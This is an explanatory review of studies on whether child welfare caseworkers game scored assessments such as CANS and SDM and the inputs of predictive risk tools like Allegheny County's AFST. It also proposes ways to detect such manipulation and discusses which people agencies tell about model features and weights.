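In two interview studies from the United States, some child welfare workers described choosing or changing answers on a scored assessment to get the result they wanted. Neither study counted how often this happens, though both contain percentages that readers could mistake for such a count. Other research on these forms mostly describes workers who fill them in but pay little attention to the result.

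### CANS and foster payments

The most detailed evidence comes from a private agency in Wisconsin that used CANS to calculate payments to foster parents. The agency served about 1,300 children under contract to the state. For *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, a researcher spent eight months there in 2019 and 2020, observing 15 planning meetings and 40 permanency consultations (meetings on how to move a child from foster care to a permanent home) and interviewing 20 staff members.

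Caseworkers there completed CANS within 30 days of a child entering care or moving to a new home, and again every six months. They rated the child's recent behaviour on a form that, according to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, has 104 items. The software used the ratings to calculate a payment, which was higher for children with greater mental health needs. If the foster parents thought the payment was too low, caseworkers changed the ratings to raise it, which meets all three conditions for gaming.

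Many of these workers wanted to keep the child in the same foster home. Staff said that the basic payment was low, that good foster homes were scarce, and that several foster parents had given notice because they couldn't afford to continue. Some also objected that when foster parents helped a child recover, the child's score fell at the next assessment and the foster parents' pay fell with it. One consultant described a child who became severely ill around the holidays every year and needed round-the-clock care, so a foster parent had to give up a job. The form covered only the previous 30 days, so it missed this for most of the year. But a case manager said her colleagues wanted a good rate partly to avoid conflict with foster parents.

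The study's percentages come from the 20 interviews, and they measure different things:

| What interviewees said | Number out of 20 |
|---|---|
| CANS is inflexible, and this frustrates them | 18 |
| Caseworkers game CANS to get higher payments | 18 |
| New caseworkers learn from colleagues and experience to handle its conflicts by gaming it | 10 |
| Inflated scores lead to services that children do not need | 12 |

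The first row reports an opinion of the tool. The second shows that nearly everyone interviewed knew about the gaming, but 18 people could know about the same few cases. The third suggests that the practice was established enough for newcomers to pick it up. None of these figures measures the share of caseworkers who game CANS or the share of assessments that contain a false rating.

Few of the interviewees were caseworkers, either. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, a later study of the same system, lists what seem to be the same interviewees, including eight supervisors, five permanency consultants and only two case managers. There were so few case managers because the researchers wanted experienced staff and most case managers leave within two years. Much of the testimony is therefore about what other people do. Supervisors are well placed to know, however, and one said that supervisors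 were also pressured to score children higher.

Caseworkers at this agency could instead ask openly for an "exceptional rate", an additional sum for costs such as transport or therapy, which a supervisor had to approve. One supervisor said that busy staff were unlikely to think of it until they were submitting the assessment, a day before it was due. Two data specialists added that caseworkers' yearly performance ratings depended on submitting CANS on time. The agency had therefore made it harder to request the money honestly than to change a few ratings on the assessment, which was quicker.

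Some inflated scores came from foster parents, who had the same reason to exaggerate a child's problems. Caseworkers were supposed to talk to teachers and others as well, but often had time only for the foster parents. A caseworker who records an exaggerated account in good faith isn't gaming the tool, but the score is just as high. The interviews show that both caseworkers and foster parents inflated scores, but not how much of the inflation came from each. An agency that kept every version of a CANS form could at least count the ratings that rose after the payment appeared on the screen.

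An inflated score could harm the child, whoever inflated it. One case manager described a child whom the agency sent to therapy because of an exaggerated account of the child's behaviour. When the therapist asked why the child was so sad, the child replied, "I'm not sad."

### Two other forms at the same agency

Staff at the agency also used an assessment called Seven Essential Ingredients (7ei), and the study describes no gaming of it. A team met to score the child and the caregivers in seven areas, such as relationships and emotional regulation, and used the scores to plan next steps. Higher scores were associated with more stable placements, so managers could have combined the seven scores into an index that predicted stability. They refused, telling the researcher that staff are more likely to manipulate an assessment tied to a single number.

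This is the untested judgement of experienced managers. 7ei also differed from CANS in several other ways, any of which could explain why staff didn't change the scores. It didn't set anyone's pay, colleagues scored it together, and the agency had designed it itself and trained people to use it. The agency did use 7ei to track its own progress, so the scores had some consequences.

The state required staff to complete a third form, which screened foster children over ten for signs of sex trafficking. If they ticked three "at-risk" indicators, or a single more serious one, they had to refer the case to a specialist team, and the child could lose a trusted case manager. Fifteen of the 20 interviewees disliked this rule. By the reasoning of the previous section, they had a motive to leave a box unticked.

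However, staff described complying with the tool's result. One supervisor's team had known a 12-year-old boy for years and thought they understood his behaviour, but they referred him even though it "felt very odd". A supervisor on the specialist team complained of an influx of needless calls. So a binding result that workers disagree with is not enough to produce gaming. Perhaps staff were afraid of being wrong about trafficking. Also, unlike with CANS, no foster parent was pressing them for a different answer.

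### A risk score that binds, and one that doesn't

Bosk (2015), in *All Unhappy Families*, studied a form with graver consequences than a payment. She interviewed 66 child protection workers in two states, which she doesn't name, that both used the SDM risk assessment. In State A the legislature had made SDM compulsory. Once an investigator there had substantiated a case, meaning that she thought it more likely than not that abuse or neglect had occurred, the risk level largely settled what came next:

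- At low or moderate risk, the case went into Category III, and the agency recommended services to the family.
- At high risk, it went into Category II. Services became compulsory, and the parent's name went on a state register of people responsible for abuse or neglect.

Workers could raise the risk level but had no permitted way to lower it. One worker, Jade (all names are pseudonyms), had a case in which a mother scored high largely because she had been raped as a child, later had a violent husband, and had four children, one of them seriously ill. The mother worked with children, so being on the register put her job at risk.

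Of the 35 workers in State A, 11 felt free to adjust their answers to get the result they wanted. They tended to judge a case first and fill in the form afterwards. Matt wrote the risk category into his report before he looked at the computed risk level. He estimated, no doubt loosely, that the two disagreed in one case in a thousand. When they did, he either softened an answer or changed the category. William said his own view of the risk conflicted with the computed level in about 60 percent of his cases, and he thought it right to adjust the form because the results decided people's lives. Jackie believed workers manipulated answers most in cases that could put somebody on the register.

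These workers were describing their own conduct and reasons, so their accounts are better evidence of motive than the CANS interviews, where most people were talking about their colleagues. They may have been boasting a little, and others may have kept quiet, but what Matt and William said is hard to read as an account of honest error.

Bosk's summary is that about a third of workers in State A either scored the form to match a decision they had already made or changed their answers afterwards, but it would still be a mistake to say that a third gamed it. *The Goldilocks Problem* (Bosk, 2017), a conference abstract on the same research, instead describes a third as ignoring the policy entirely. Jennifer, one of the 11, said that she left the form until the end and that it had no influence on her decisions, but she doesn't mention altering it in the passages that Bosk quotes. All 35 were also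 volunteers, recruited at training courses, at a staff meeting and by word of mouth. Bosk's total counts workers rather than forms, so someone who adjusts one form in a thousand counts the same as someone who adjusts half of them.

William also showed how hard it can be to separate gaming from interpretation. One item asks whether the main caretaker currently has a substance abuse problem. Some of his colleagues answer yes for a parent in treatment, reasoning that anyone in treatment must have a problem. William answers no if the parent went voluntarily and is doing well. If he reads the item this way in every case, he honestly disagrees with his colleagues. If he does so only when a yes would put the parent on the register, he is choosing the answer for its effect, though the completed form would look the same. Choosing it that way is gaming if the official definition rules out his reading,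 and State A did give workers definitions and examples for each item.

The other 24 workers felt bound by the result. Lila went over one assessment three times hoping for a lower score, but kept the high one because she would not "fudge it". Angela rechecked hers in case she had clicked the wrong button. Eleven workers resented the loss of discretion, while the other 13 welcomed it because the form kept their personal feelings out of the decision and relieved them of some of the responsibility.

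Keisha, one of the workers who trusted the form, influenced a case by improving the home, without giving false answers. She visited a trailer where a mother and two children slept in the living room because rubbish, up to five feet deep, blocked the bedrooms. If she had completed the assessment then, the children would probably have gone into care. With her supervisor's permission, she kept the investigation open for about six months, hired a dumpster and helped clear out the trailer. She may have bent a different rule, since by her own account she should have substantiated neglect.

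The workers who felt free to steer results tended to be white, male or more experienced. With only 35 people, this could easily be chance. If the pattern is real, how likely a family is to get an unofficial correction depends on which worker gets the case, and the state adopted SDM largely to prevent that kind of inconsistency.

In State B, where Bosk interviewed 31 workers, staff had to complete the risk assessment but could decide as they saw fit. Most said it had little or no effect on what they did. One investigator estimated that about half of her cases scored as low risk but that the agency was staying involved anyway.

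Bosk and Feely (2020), in *The goldilocks problem*, compared the two states and argued that the differences in how they used the form did not originate with individual workers. They partly blamed an unresolved conflict in the form between statistical and clinical judgement. The form's developers wanted workers to combine the score with their own assessment, but gave very little guidance on how. State A in effect told workers to follow the score, while State B let them disregard it.

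*Too Hot or Too Cold?*, the University of Connecticut's summary of this research in UConn Today, describes workers in State A, the stricter state, who changed scores in both directions. The downward changes are unsurprising, but the upward ones are odd because State A allowed workers to raise the level with an override. Some may have found it easier to change an answer, like the caseworkers who didn't bother with the exceptional rate.

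The contrast between the states fits the idea that people change their answers when a decision depends on them. But the comparison was not an experiment, and the states differed in their laws and procedures, and probably in much else that affects how workers fill in forms.

Bosk reports that Lyle and Graham (2000), in *Looks can be deceiving*, found workers elsewhere inflating risk scores to obtain services for their clients. Whether workers raise or lower a score seems to depend on what the agency does with it. A high score brought money to foster parents in Wisconsin and services to these clients, so workers raised it. In State A, a high score could put a parent on a register, and the workers Bosk quotes mostly talked about lowering it.

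### Late forms and ignored forms

Gillingham and Humphreys (2010) observed child protection staff in Queensland, Australia, who used four SDM tools when taking in and investigating reports. The staff did not use the tools as the designers intended, and the tools tended to hinder the development of their expertise. In a separate paper on one of the four, the Family Risk Evaluation Tool, Gillingham found that practitioners didn't use it to make decisions and saw it as "just another form to fill in".

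"Not used as intended" can mean anything from falsifying an answer to filling in a form just to get it done, so findings like these do not by themselves show gaming, although people sometimes cite them as evidence of it. A worker who ignores a score may still have a reason to falsify it if the agency acts on it. Matt, for example, thought the risk assessment was useless as a guide, but it determined the category of his cases, so he had to make the assessment and the category agree.

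Queensland may have stopped using the family risk tool since then. Queensland Government's *Structured Decision Making* (2025), the policy in force since April 2025, lists forms for assessing safety and the strengths and needs of parents and children, but none for evaluating family risk.

Lateness is similarly ambiguous. Jennifer told Bosk that she was supposed to complete a safety assessment near the start of an investigation, when it could help protect the child, but that she did it at the end, when she was ready to close the case. An auditor would catch this by comparing dates, but the dates wouldn't show whether the answers were accurate. Checking the answers against the case file would reveal some errors, but not whether the worker had misread the question, rushed the form or wanted a particular result. Haste alone could account for many errors. A consultant at the Wisconsin agency said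 that a proper CANS assessment can take hours, which staff didn't have.

### Checking the scores against other records

Researchers can also set the interviews aside and compare a worker's ratings with what she wrote elsewhere. Saxena, Repaci and colleagues (2022), in *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, did this with 2,000 cases from Washington State. Caseworkers there had completed the Washington Assessment of Risk Model (WARM), which runs from 0 for no risk to 5 for high risk. They had also written casenotes, and an earlier research team had coded the risks mentioned in the notes. The two often disagreed:

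| Risk factor | Notes described a risk, WARM showed none | Notes said no risk, WARM showed moderate or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe home | 31.5% | 2.7% |
| No basic resources | 22.6% | 3.7% |
| Child's negative emotional condition | 17.8% | 8.4% |
| Child's difficult behaviour | 13.2% | 7.7% |
| Child unable to protect himself or herself | 2.3% | 45.4% |

The middle column shows percentages of the cases whose notes described that risk, and the right column shows percentages of the cases whose notes ruled it out. For the first four factors, workers were more likely to leave a risk off the form than to add one. An overworked caseworker had a reason to leave risks off, because a low overall rating led to a brief investigation that didn't require a visit to the family, while a rating of 3 or more led to a full one. But a caseworker might also enter zeros just from being in a hurry.

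Saxena and colleagues warn that the percentages don't measure accuracy, because the same caseworker produced both records and either could be right. In one example they give, both records are true. A worker establishes that someone sexually abused a child and rates the risk as high, but her notes say there is no continuing danger because a parent has since taken steps to protect the child. Workers may also have written their notes later, when they remembered the case less well or the family's situation had changed. An agency could use mismatches like these to decide which forms to look at again, but would learn very little from them about why the worker filled in the forms as she did.

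The same study found that the overall risk rating depended heavily on items based on the caseworker's impression. The strongest predictor was how well the parent cooperated with the agency. Each extra point on that item multiplied the odds of a finding of continuing risk by about 1.5. Parents rated as uncooperative also tended to receive poor ratings for parenting skills and protection of the child.

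This result has at least three possible explanations. Parents who refuse help may be more dangerous. A caseworker who finds a parent difficult may rate everything about that parent more harshly without noticing. Or the caseworker may have reached a conclusion first and then filled in the items to support it. Only the third could be gaming, and nothing in the data distinguishes it from the other two.

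In *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024) compared assessment scores with what later happened to families. They had records of 277 families from an agency in the Midwest, and some of them had scores on two assessments, one that parents complete about their own attitudes and one that caseworkers complete. They trained statistical models on the scores to predict which children would return to their parents. The best model that used only scores was right about 86 percent of the time, but more than 80 percent of the children returned home. The model identified only 16.7 percent of the children who did not.

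That last figure is less informative than it looks, because the published error rates imply that the model's test group contained only six such families and that the model found one of them. The better model using the caseworkers' scores alone found one of 11.

Moon and colleagues suggest that motives may have shaped the scores. Parents wanted their children back, and the caseworkers worked on a team meant to reunite families, so both had a reason to record progress. This is plausible, but the study couldn't test it, and honest scores might also fail to predict what a court will decide. Moon and colleagues rely on the CANS study for their claim that caseworkers often adjust scores, so the two studies shouldn't count as independent evidence of gaming.

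To recognise gaming in a set of scores, a researcher would first have to know how much honest workers disagree. *Perception of risk among child protection workers* (2008) used a design that could help measure this. Sixty-three social workers in Ontario each read two of eight written cases, assigned at random, and rated the risk to the child on a short version of the province's form. Everyone who read a given case had the same facts, and no real family's future depended on the answer, so differences between the ratings would reflect judgement or carelessness rather than an attempt to steer the outcome.

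A study of gaming could extend this by telling half the workers that a high score would put the parent on a register, and the other half that the score was for research only. If the first group gave lower ratings to the same families, neither the facts nor ordinary carelessness could explain the gap. Some of the gap might still come from workers cautiously reading ambiguous items more generously when more depends on the score, so the study would need to include items for which the rules allow only one answer. Workers may also be more scrupulous about an invented family than about one whose children they have met, in which case the experiment would understate gaming at work.

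## Do workers change the inputs of predictive risk models?

There is much less evidence of gaming in predictive risk models than in scored assessments such as CANS and SDM. In the most detailed study of the people who use the AFST, one of 13 workers described something close to it. But researchers have hardly looked for it, since most studies measure what workers decide after seeing a score and few examine what they entered beforehand.

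### How Allegheny workers explored the AFST

Kawakami and colleagues visited the Allegheny County hotline twice within two weeks and spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. The county had then been using the AFST for about five years, and eight of the 13 workers had held their jobs for at least that long. The researchers watched screeners take 32 calls, and in seven cases the screener then used the tool to make a recommendation. They also watched two supervisors make 14 decisions.

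The county had deliberately told these workers little about the model to discourage gaming. Workers remembered some training from years earlier on how to run the tool and view the score, but few remembered learning which features it used or how much each one counted. One screener asked the interviewer how the tool worked, and another wondered whether a dead relative could affect a score.

Workers tried to figure out for themselves how the tool scored referrals. Screeners looked up a family's history and guessed the score before running the tool, sometimes as a game with colleagues. When a score surprised them, they talked it over, although officially only one screener and one supervisor handle each referral. Screeners and supervisors also ran the tool on slightly different versions of the same referral. To find out how much a relative's records affected the score, a worker might leave the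 relative out, note the score, then add the relative and run the tool again.

Workers often predicted scores accurately, and many of their beliefs were at least partly right:

| What workers believed | How it compared with the model |
|---|---|
| Families with many past referrals score higher | Right |
| Families with more contact with public services score higher | Partly right: substance abuse records raised the score slightly, but records of neurotic disorders lowered it slightly, and the model no longer used welfare records |
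| Referrals with more people on them score higher | Partly right: more victims, parents or alleged perpetrators raised the score, but more children lowered it |
| Younger alleged victims score higher | Largely right |
| The type of allegation has little or no effect (some workers) | Wrong since late 2018 |

Some of these weights may date from Version 1.

Even workers who knew whether an input raised or lowered the score probably didn't know by how much. One screener said that staff kept assuming a single factor must be driving the score. A supervisor had seen a score fall from 14 to 7 between runs with no apparent change in the inputs. A screener who wanted to raise a score from 16 to 18 would therefore have had to rely largely on trial and error, which the reruns show was possible.

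### Which of these behaviours count as gaming?

Most of what the workers described fails at least one of the three conditions for gaming.

| What workers did or described | Did they change an entry? | Why? | Is it gaming? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessed scores with colleagues | No | Curiosity | No |
| Left a relative out, then ran the tool again with everyone included | Yes, for one run | To learn how the relative affected the score | No |
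| Agreed with a score against their own judgement | No | To avoid criticism or extra work | No |
| Overrode a score | No | To get a different decision openly | No |
| Held back on allegation types | Possibly | To avoid an unfairly high score | Close to it |

The workers who left out a relative did so only to test the tool. Kawakami and colleagues do not describe any worker who left out a relative to get a preferred score.

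The last row is based on one remark by a worker who believed, correctly, that allegation types affected the score and did not want "to go super crazy on allegations" if that would raise it unfairly. The published paper gives a speaker code for most quotations but not for this one, and its authors say they left the codes off a few sensitive quotations.

This worker seems willing to choose entries for their effect on the score. Whether that would break the recording rules depends on what the callers had said and how many categories the county expects a screener to record. Suppose a caller says that a mother drinks heavily and has missed her son's hospital appointments. A screener could enter caregiver substance abuse, medical neglect and general neglect. If general neglect only repeats medical neglect, leaving it off may be good recording. Leaving off substance abuse would be gaming if the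 rules require the screener to record it. The worker's remark could refer to either kind of omission. It also describes a general reluctance, and the researchers don't report seeing the worker act on it.

Kawakami and colleagues point out that the AFST draws on the saved referral record, so a worker cannot change the inputs much without making the record less thorough or less accurate. For example, a screener who deletes a father to lower the score also removes him from the referral that her supervisor reads. This should deter large changes more than small ones, because a supervisor is unlikely to notice one missing allegation category.

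The pressure not to override the tool too often gave workers a motive to game it. They knew that an analytics team met monthly to discuss how often staff had overridden the "mandatory" category. None knew of a fixed limit, but they sensed that they had exceeded one in some months.

Workers instead described giving in to the AFST. Some said they sometimes agreed with it against their own judgement. One screener, who claimed that the score had never changed a recommendation, switched from screening a referral out to screening it in while a researcher watched. The screener said the high score made this necessary, although it was below the level for a "mandatory" screen-in. A worker who disagrees with a score can go along with it, which takes less effort than gaming the inputs or overriding the score.

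Workers' distrust of the tool could encourage gaming or make it pointless. One screener said that using the AFST without knowing its data was like religious faith, and others thought the tool unreliable. A worker who thinks a score is wrong has a reason to secretly change the inputs to correct it. But most of these workers also said that the score played a minor part in their decisions, so they would gain little by changing it.

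The study could easily have missed gaming. If screeners gamed one referral in 20, a researcher who watched seven referrals would see no gaming about 70 percent of the time (0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70), even if nobody behaved differently while being watched. The interviews also focused mainly on how workers relied on the tool. Kawakami and colleagues call gaming a real concern in child welfare, but they cite the Wisconsin study of CANS, so their warning is not separate evidence about predictive models.

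An earlier survey has a similar weakness. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that nearly three quarters of call screeners occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11 percent saw one frequently. They said they responded by telling a supervisor, reviewing the available data or contacting technology staff. None of these responses is gaming, but few people would admit to falsifying a record in a survey for their employer's evaluation.

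Kawakami and colleagues doubt that withholding information achieved its aim, because they saw workers learn about the model despite the restriction, form their own beliefs about it, and act on those beliefs. They call the result unclear, and their evidence supports no stronger conclusion because they had no comparison group of screeners who knew the weights.

### The backlog of late 2017

In late 2017, hotline staff in Allegheny County bypassed the AFST without changing its inputs. According to the Department of Human Services, turnover and medical leave had left the hotline short-staffed while calls were increasing. The overwhelmed staff stopped following the full procedure and used the information in each referral to classify it as serious, possibly serious or probably not serious. Some referrals they had judged probably not serious later received high-risk scores, sometimes after a week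 or two.

The staff delayed scoring referrals until the score could no longer influence which ones they dealt with first. This wasn't gaming the tool, since they didn't choose any entry to get a particular score. But for a child in danger, a two-week delay could be as harmful as a falsely low score.

The department had no monitoring that would have caught the problem, and frontline managers did not report it. By its own account, the department was lucky to find out. If a whole hotline could depart from procedure without the department noticing, a single screener could probably leave out an uncle without the county noticing. The fact that the county hasn't noticed screeners gaming the AFST is therefore weaker evidence that they don't.

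The county then gave the hotline extra support and began to monitor how long referrals waited for a first score and for a decision. This monitoring would reveal another backlog, but it would not show whether a worker had left a relative off a referral or chosen a milder allegation type.

### Colorado teams that discounted the score

Douglas County, Colorado, recorded its screening teams soon after it introduced a similar model, the Douglas County Decision Aide. Wildeman and three co-authors analysed transcripts of 41 meetings, which covered 207 referrals. The county had randomly assigned some teams to see the score. It told those teams to discuss the referral and reach an assessment before looking at the score, then consider the score in their final decision.

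These caseworkers had three hours of mandatory training that left out the technical details, and some admitted they hadn't read the materials. Like the Allegheny screeners, they made a game of guessing scores. They expected a long family history to produce a high number, and some assumed that a parent's criminal record counted, though the model used only child welfare and public benefits data.

Workers accepted a score without criticism when it matched their view. Otherwise, they usually explained it away by saying that the model gave too much weight to old events or to alcohol, or that it lacked facts they knew. One team screened out a referral with a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the earlier concerns. In the transcripts, only two high scores changed the decision, a 16 for a child with unexplained lacerations and a 20 in a case of alleged sexual abuse.

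Wildeman and his co-authors found that caseworkers did not oppose the tool as such or treat it as a threat to their professional authority. This doesn't settle whether workers game predictive models, since gaming is covert and these teams had almost no opportunity for it. The software computed the scores once a day from historical records, without using the content of the current report, so a team could not change an allegation to get a different score. A hotline worker might have affected the score earlier through the people listed on the referral, but the recordings don't cover that stage.

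The teams also had little to gain from changing the inputs, because they could disregard the score. In one discussion, though, caseworkers worried that a referral's score might lead a supervisor to overturn their decision to screen it out. A study with more of this pressure, and with control over the inputs, would better test whether workers game the tool. The caseworkers also knew that researchers were recording them, but they did not know what the researchers wanted to find out.

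Supervisors in another county in the western United States could avoid the score even more easily, by leaving it unopened. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes the county's model, which has 460 features and excludes the current referral by design. The county encouraged the supervisor who led each screening meeting to consult the score but did not require it. The software could show scores only at morning meetings, and the published counts imply that teams consulted them for about three quarters of the children discussed there.

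Staff could also have kept a score out of the discussion by sending the referral to an afternoon meeting. If they had often done this with high-risk families, afternoon scores should have been higher, but the average was 11 at both times of day. Referrals in the top risk category were more common in the afternoon, at 18 percent compared with 16 percent. Different people call the hotline at different hours, which could explain a gap that small.

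### What would a direct test look for?

A literature search found no study that directly measured whether workers manipulate a child welfare model's inputs, either from logs of repeated runs or from scores clustered at a threshold. Randomised trials have measured other outcomes. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, gave supervisors in Northampton County a score for some of 4,752 child referrals and measured its effects on services, foster placements and later reports. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied whom workers investigated and whether children came to harm.

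One possible test is to look at scores around 18, where the high-risk protocol begins. If screeners push referrals over this threshold, there should be too few referrals at 17 and too many at 18, a pattern economists call bunching. Pushing referrals under the threshold would produce the reverse. It is easier to raise a score by just enough than to lower it by just enough, because a screener who sees a 17 knows the referral is one point short, while a screener who sees only the words "high-risk protocol" can't tell an 18 from a 20.

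Unless gaming is common, bunching is hard to detect. The county received 11,751 GPS referrals in 2017, and most of them got a score. Suppose that in one year 850 referrals would honestly score 17 and another 850 would score 18:

| Share of 17s that screeners push to 18 | Referrals at 17 | Referrals at 18 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 850 | 850 | 0 |
| 2% | 833 | 867 | 34 |
| 10% | 765 | 935 | 170 |

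Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 40 in either direction. An analyst would therefore probably notice if screeners pushed one in 10 of the 17s over the threshold, but not if they pushed one in 50.

The honest numbers at 17 and 18 need not be equal, either, because the screen shows only the highest score on the referral. If a referral has two children, and each is equally likely to get any score from 1 to 20 independently of the other, the chance that the higher score is exactly k is:

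(k² − (k − 1)²) / 400 = (2k − 1) / 400

This comes to 8.25 percent for 17 and 8.75 percent for 18. Without any gaming, 10,000 such referrals would include 50 more at 18 than at 17, a bigger gap than the one in the second row of the table. Real siblings have similar scores, so the true figures would differ, but the analyst still couldn't assume that the two scores should be equally common.

She would need a comparison group whose scores nobody has a reason to change. Allegheny County has one, because the software also scores CPS referrals, as Rittenhouse and colleagues note, and the county has to investigate those whatever the score. A dip in the number of referrals scoring 17 would be suspicious if it appeared among GPS referrals but not CPS referrals. A cluster of scores near a threshold would also be suspicious if it moved when the threshold did. The county raised the limit for its low-risk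 protocol from 10 to 12 in October 2019, so screeners who wanted to close referrals should have started aiming for 12.

Rittenhouse and colleagues studied racial disparities with some of the data needed for such a test. For each referral, they have the score from the version in use at the time. For referrals since January 2013, they also have a recalculated Version 3 score. Only the original score would be suitable, because a screener who raised a Version 1 score to 18 may have left the Version 3 score at 15. For Version 1, the analyst would also need the removal score rather than the displayed score, because only the removal score triggered the "mandatory" label (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*).

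Even a clear cluster of scores just above the threshold could have an innocent cause. A supervisor may send back a referral that has too little information to decide on, and the screener may then learn about a father and properly add him. If supervisors do this most often when the score is just below the threshold, these legitimate additions will push referrals over it. Looking for a cluster would also miss a screener who raises a score from 9 to 14 to strengthen her argument.

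The county's log of every run would provide more evidence, although any single change could be a test of the tool, a correction or gaming. An analyst could compare how often screeners add people after a first score of 17 and after a first score of 14. Late information should arrive about equally often in both cases, so a much higher rate at 17 would suggest that screeners are reacting to the score.

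The analyst would have to exclude reruns with a technical cause. Screeners told the county's early evaluators that the system was slow and sometimes timed out before giving a score. Scores can also change when the underlying records change, which might explain why the supervisor's score fell from 14 to 7.

A log of reruns would miss anyone who steers the score before the first run, as the worker who held back on allegations may have done. Reviewers could read the notes of each call without seeing the score, choose the allegation types themselves, and compare them with the worker's. A mismatch would not prove gaming, just as it did not in Saxena and colleagues' comparison of caseworkers' notes with risk ratings. The reviewers would have to check whether the omissions were concentrated among families for whom a screener would expect a score near the threshold. If the county screened out a family's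 referral, a later one might also name a boyfriend whom the first left off.

An experiment could separate these explanations better. The software would randomly assign each referral to receive a score or not, and tell the screener which before the call. If screeners listed different people or allegations when they expected a score, that expectation must have influenced their entries. But it might only have made them more careful, since they would know the model depended on what they recorded.

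To distinguish care from gaming, the county could ask screeners to note a provisional recommendation before they complete the record. Extra care should make the entries fuller whichever way a screener leans. Gaming should lead screeners who favour an investigation to list more people with troubled histories, and those who oppose one to list fewer. These opposite changes could cancel out in an average, so an analyst who didn't know the provisional recommendations might conclude that the entries hadn't changed.

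## Who is told what about these models, and on what grounds?

The Allegheny screener who asked a researcher how the AFST worked could have found part of the answer in the list of the model's features that the county had published on its website. An agency can disclose some aspects of a model and withhold others, and it can tell some groups of people more than others. It can tell people that the tool exists, which databases it draws on, which features it uses and how much weight each feature has. It can also reveal a particular family's score or give a case-level explanation of what raised or lowered that score.

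### What Allegheny County tells each audience

The table shows the county's practice between 2019 and 2023.

| | Screeners and supervisors | Investigators and courts | Families and their lawyers | Researchers | The public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool exists | Yes | Yes | Published, but many don't know | Yes | Published |
| Data sources | Covered in training | Published | Published | Published | Published |
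| Features | Published, but few recall any training on them | Published | Published | Published | Published |
| Weights | Not told | On request | On request | Supplied | On request |
| A family's score | Highest score or a protocol label | No | No | Yes, without names | No |
| Case-level explanation | No | No | No | Could work one out | No |

A screener who looks through the underlying records can find that a father spent time in jail, but she can't see how that affected the risk score.

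Nobody outside the department routinely gets a case-level explanation, though providing one is technically feasible. The AFST adds up weighted features, so the software could list the largest terms for each child.

The rule on scores may have loosened since 2019. That year the Allegheny County Department of Human Services called its restriction the right decision but said that too many high-risk cases were still being missed after screening. It planned to consider giving the score to investigative supervisors and to the manager who oversees investigations, who would use it to help set response times and staffing. It would also consider replacing the state's required risk assessment with the score.

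### The published list and the missing weights

Vaithianathan and colleagues list the model's features in an appendix to the Version 2 methodology. The appendix's title, "Weighted Variables in AFST V2", could mislead a hurried reader, because the appendix gives no weights. For example, it lists one feature for whether the child's mother was married and another for whether Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, paid for the birth, but does not show whether either raises the score.

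The county has not always supplied the weights. In *Automating Inequality*, Eubanks (2018) praised the department for publishing the AFST's variables but reported that it and the developers had refused her direct request for the weights. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2020) later said that the weights were available on request and that it shared information about its models with any interested party, including journalists and graduate students. By July 2021, the ACLU's auditors had the weights for the version then in use.

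The county told its screeners little about the model in order to discourage gaming, so a graduate student who wrote to the department could learn more about it than a screener with five years' experience had heard from her employer. But the county's offer to share the weights does not exclude hotline staff, and anyone can read the list of features online. In practice, the restriction mostly means that the county does not teach screeners this material.

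Some of the ignorance may also come from training that faded. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Ethical Analysis* (2017), a response to two outside ethicists, describes three hours of training before the launch. Screeners discussed real referrals, looked at the scores, and talked about when a score should affect a decision. In an early 2017 survey, 94 percent said they understood what the score predicted and 89 percent said they understood the data sources. These percentages are consistent with a group of only 18 people, and people can easily say they understand a model when they don't. Still, staff seem to have felt better informed in 2017 than about four years later, after the county had replaced the model.

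### Four other arrangements

The Colorado county in *Better Together?* told its workers more about its model than Allegheny did, but told the public less. The full set of candidate features is public, but the developers and the county agreed not to disclose which ones the final model uses. The workers knew what went into the model and what it predicted. Their screen showed a score for every child, with the highest one most prominent, and the predicted chance of removal for that score. That chance was under 0.5 percent at a score of 1, 14 percent at 15 and 48 percent at 20. The workers got no explanation of why a particular score was high or low.

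This openness carried less risk than it would in Allegheny County, because the Colorado model doesn't use the current allegation. As in Allegheny, investigators had no access to the tool. They could in theory have read the score in the screening meeting notes, but the researchers heard of no case of an investigator doing so.

New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) tells its caseworkers much less. Marketplace's *NYC's child welfare agency uses AI to scrutinize marginalized families* (2025) reports that ACS uses a model that weighs 279 variables to pick out families for closer attention. EFF, a digital rights group, says the extra scrutiny can include home visits, calls to teachers and relatives, and consultations with outside experts. The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025) found that ACS does not tell families,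 their lawyers or its own caseworkers when the model flags a case.

The city had disclosed the model's existence, but this did little for the people the model affected. An essay from the Social Science Research Council traces the agency's use of predictive models back to 2017, citing a compliance report on algorithms that the city published in 2020. Several lawyers, advocates and parents who deal with ACS first heard of the model five years later, from The Markup's reporters.

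According to Defector, ACS argues that its algorithms need no public oversight because they only prioritise cases for staff to review and don't make final decisions. Allegheny County also stresses that staff make the decisions, but it publishes the features its model uses. ACS's argument also doesn't explain why a caseworker shouldn't know that the model has flagged her case. If she doesn't know about the flag, she can't adjust her records in response, but she also can't point out any mistake behind it.

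Rapid Safety Feedback is a proprietary tool that the nonprofit Eckerd and its commercial partner MindShare sold to several states. It flags open cases in which a child may be seriously harmed, so that reviewers can check the work on them. Illinois stopped using it in late 2017. Dan Hurley reported in the New York Times in January 2018 that one reason was the companies' refusal to reveal what went into the formula, even after the deaths of children whom the tool had not rated as high-risk. Without that information, the agency itself could not tell whether the model had failed, its own records had been wrong, or the deaths had been unpredictable.

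### What each reason can justify

Agencies and officials have given several reasons for withholding information, and a good reason for one restriction may not apply to another.

The risk of gaming is a reason to keep features and weights from people who control the inputs, who in Allegheny County are mainly screeners. This reason applies to the weights on allegation types and on the records of adults whom a screener might list or leave out. It is a much weaker reason to hide the weight on the mother's age when the child was born, because a screener can change that input only by leaving the child off the referral. It also doesn't explain why a judge can't see a score, since the screener finishes her entries long before a case reaches court.

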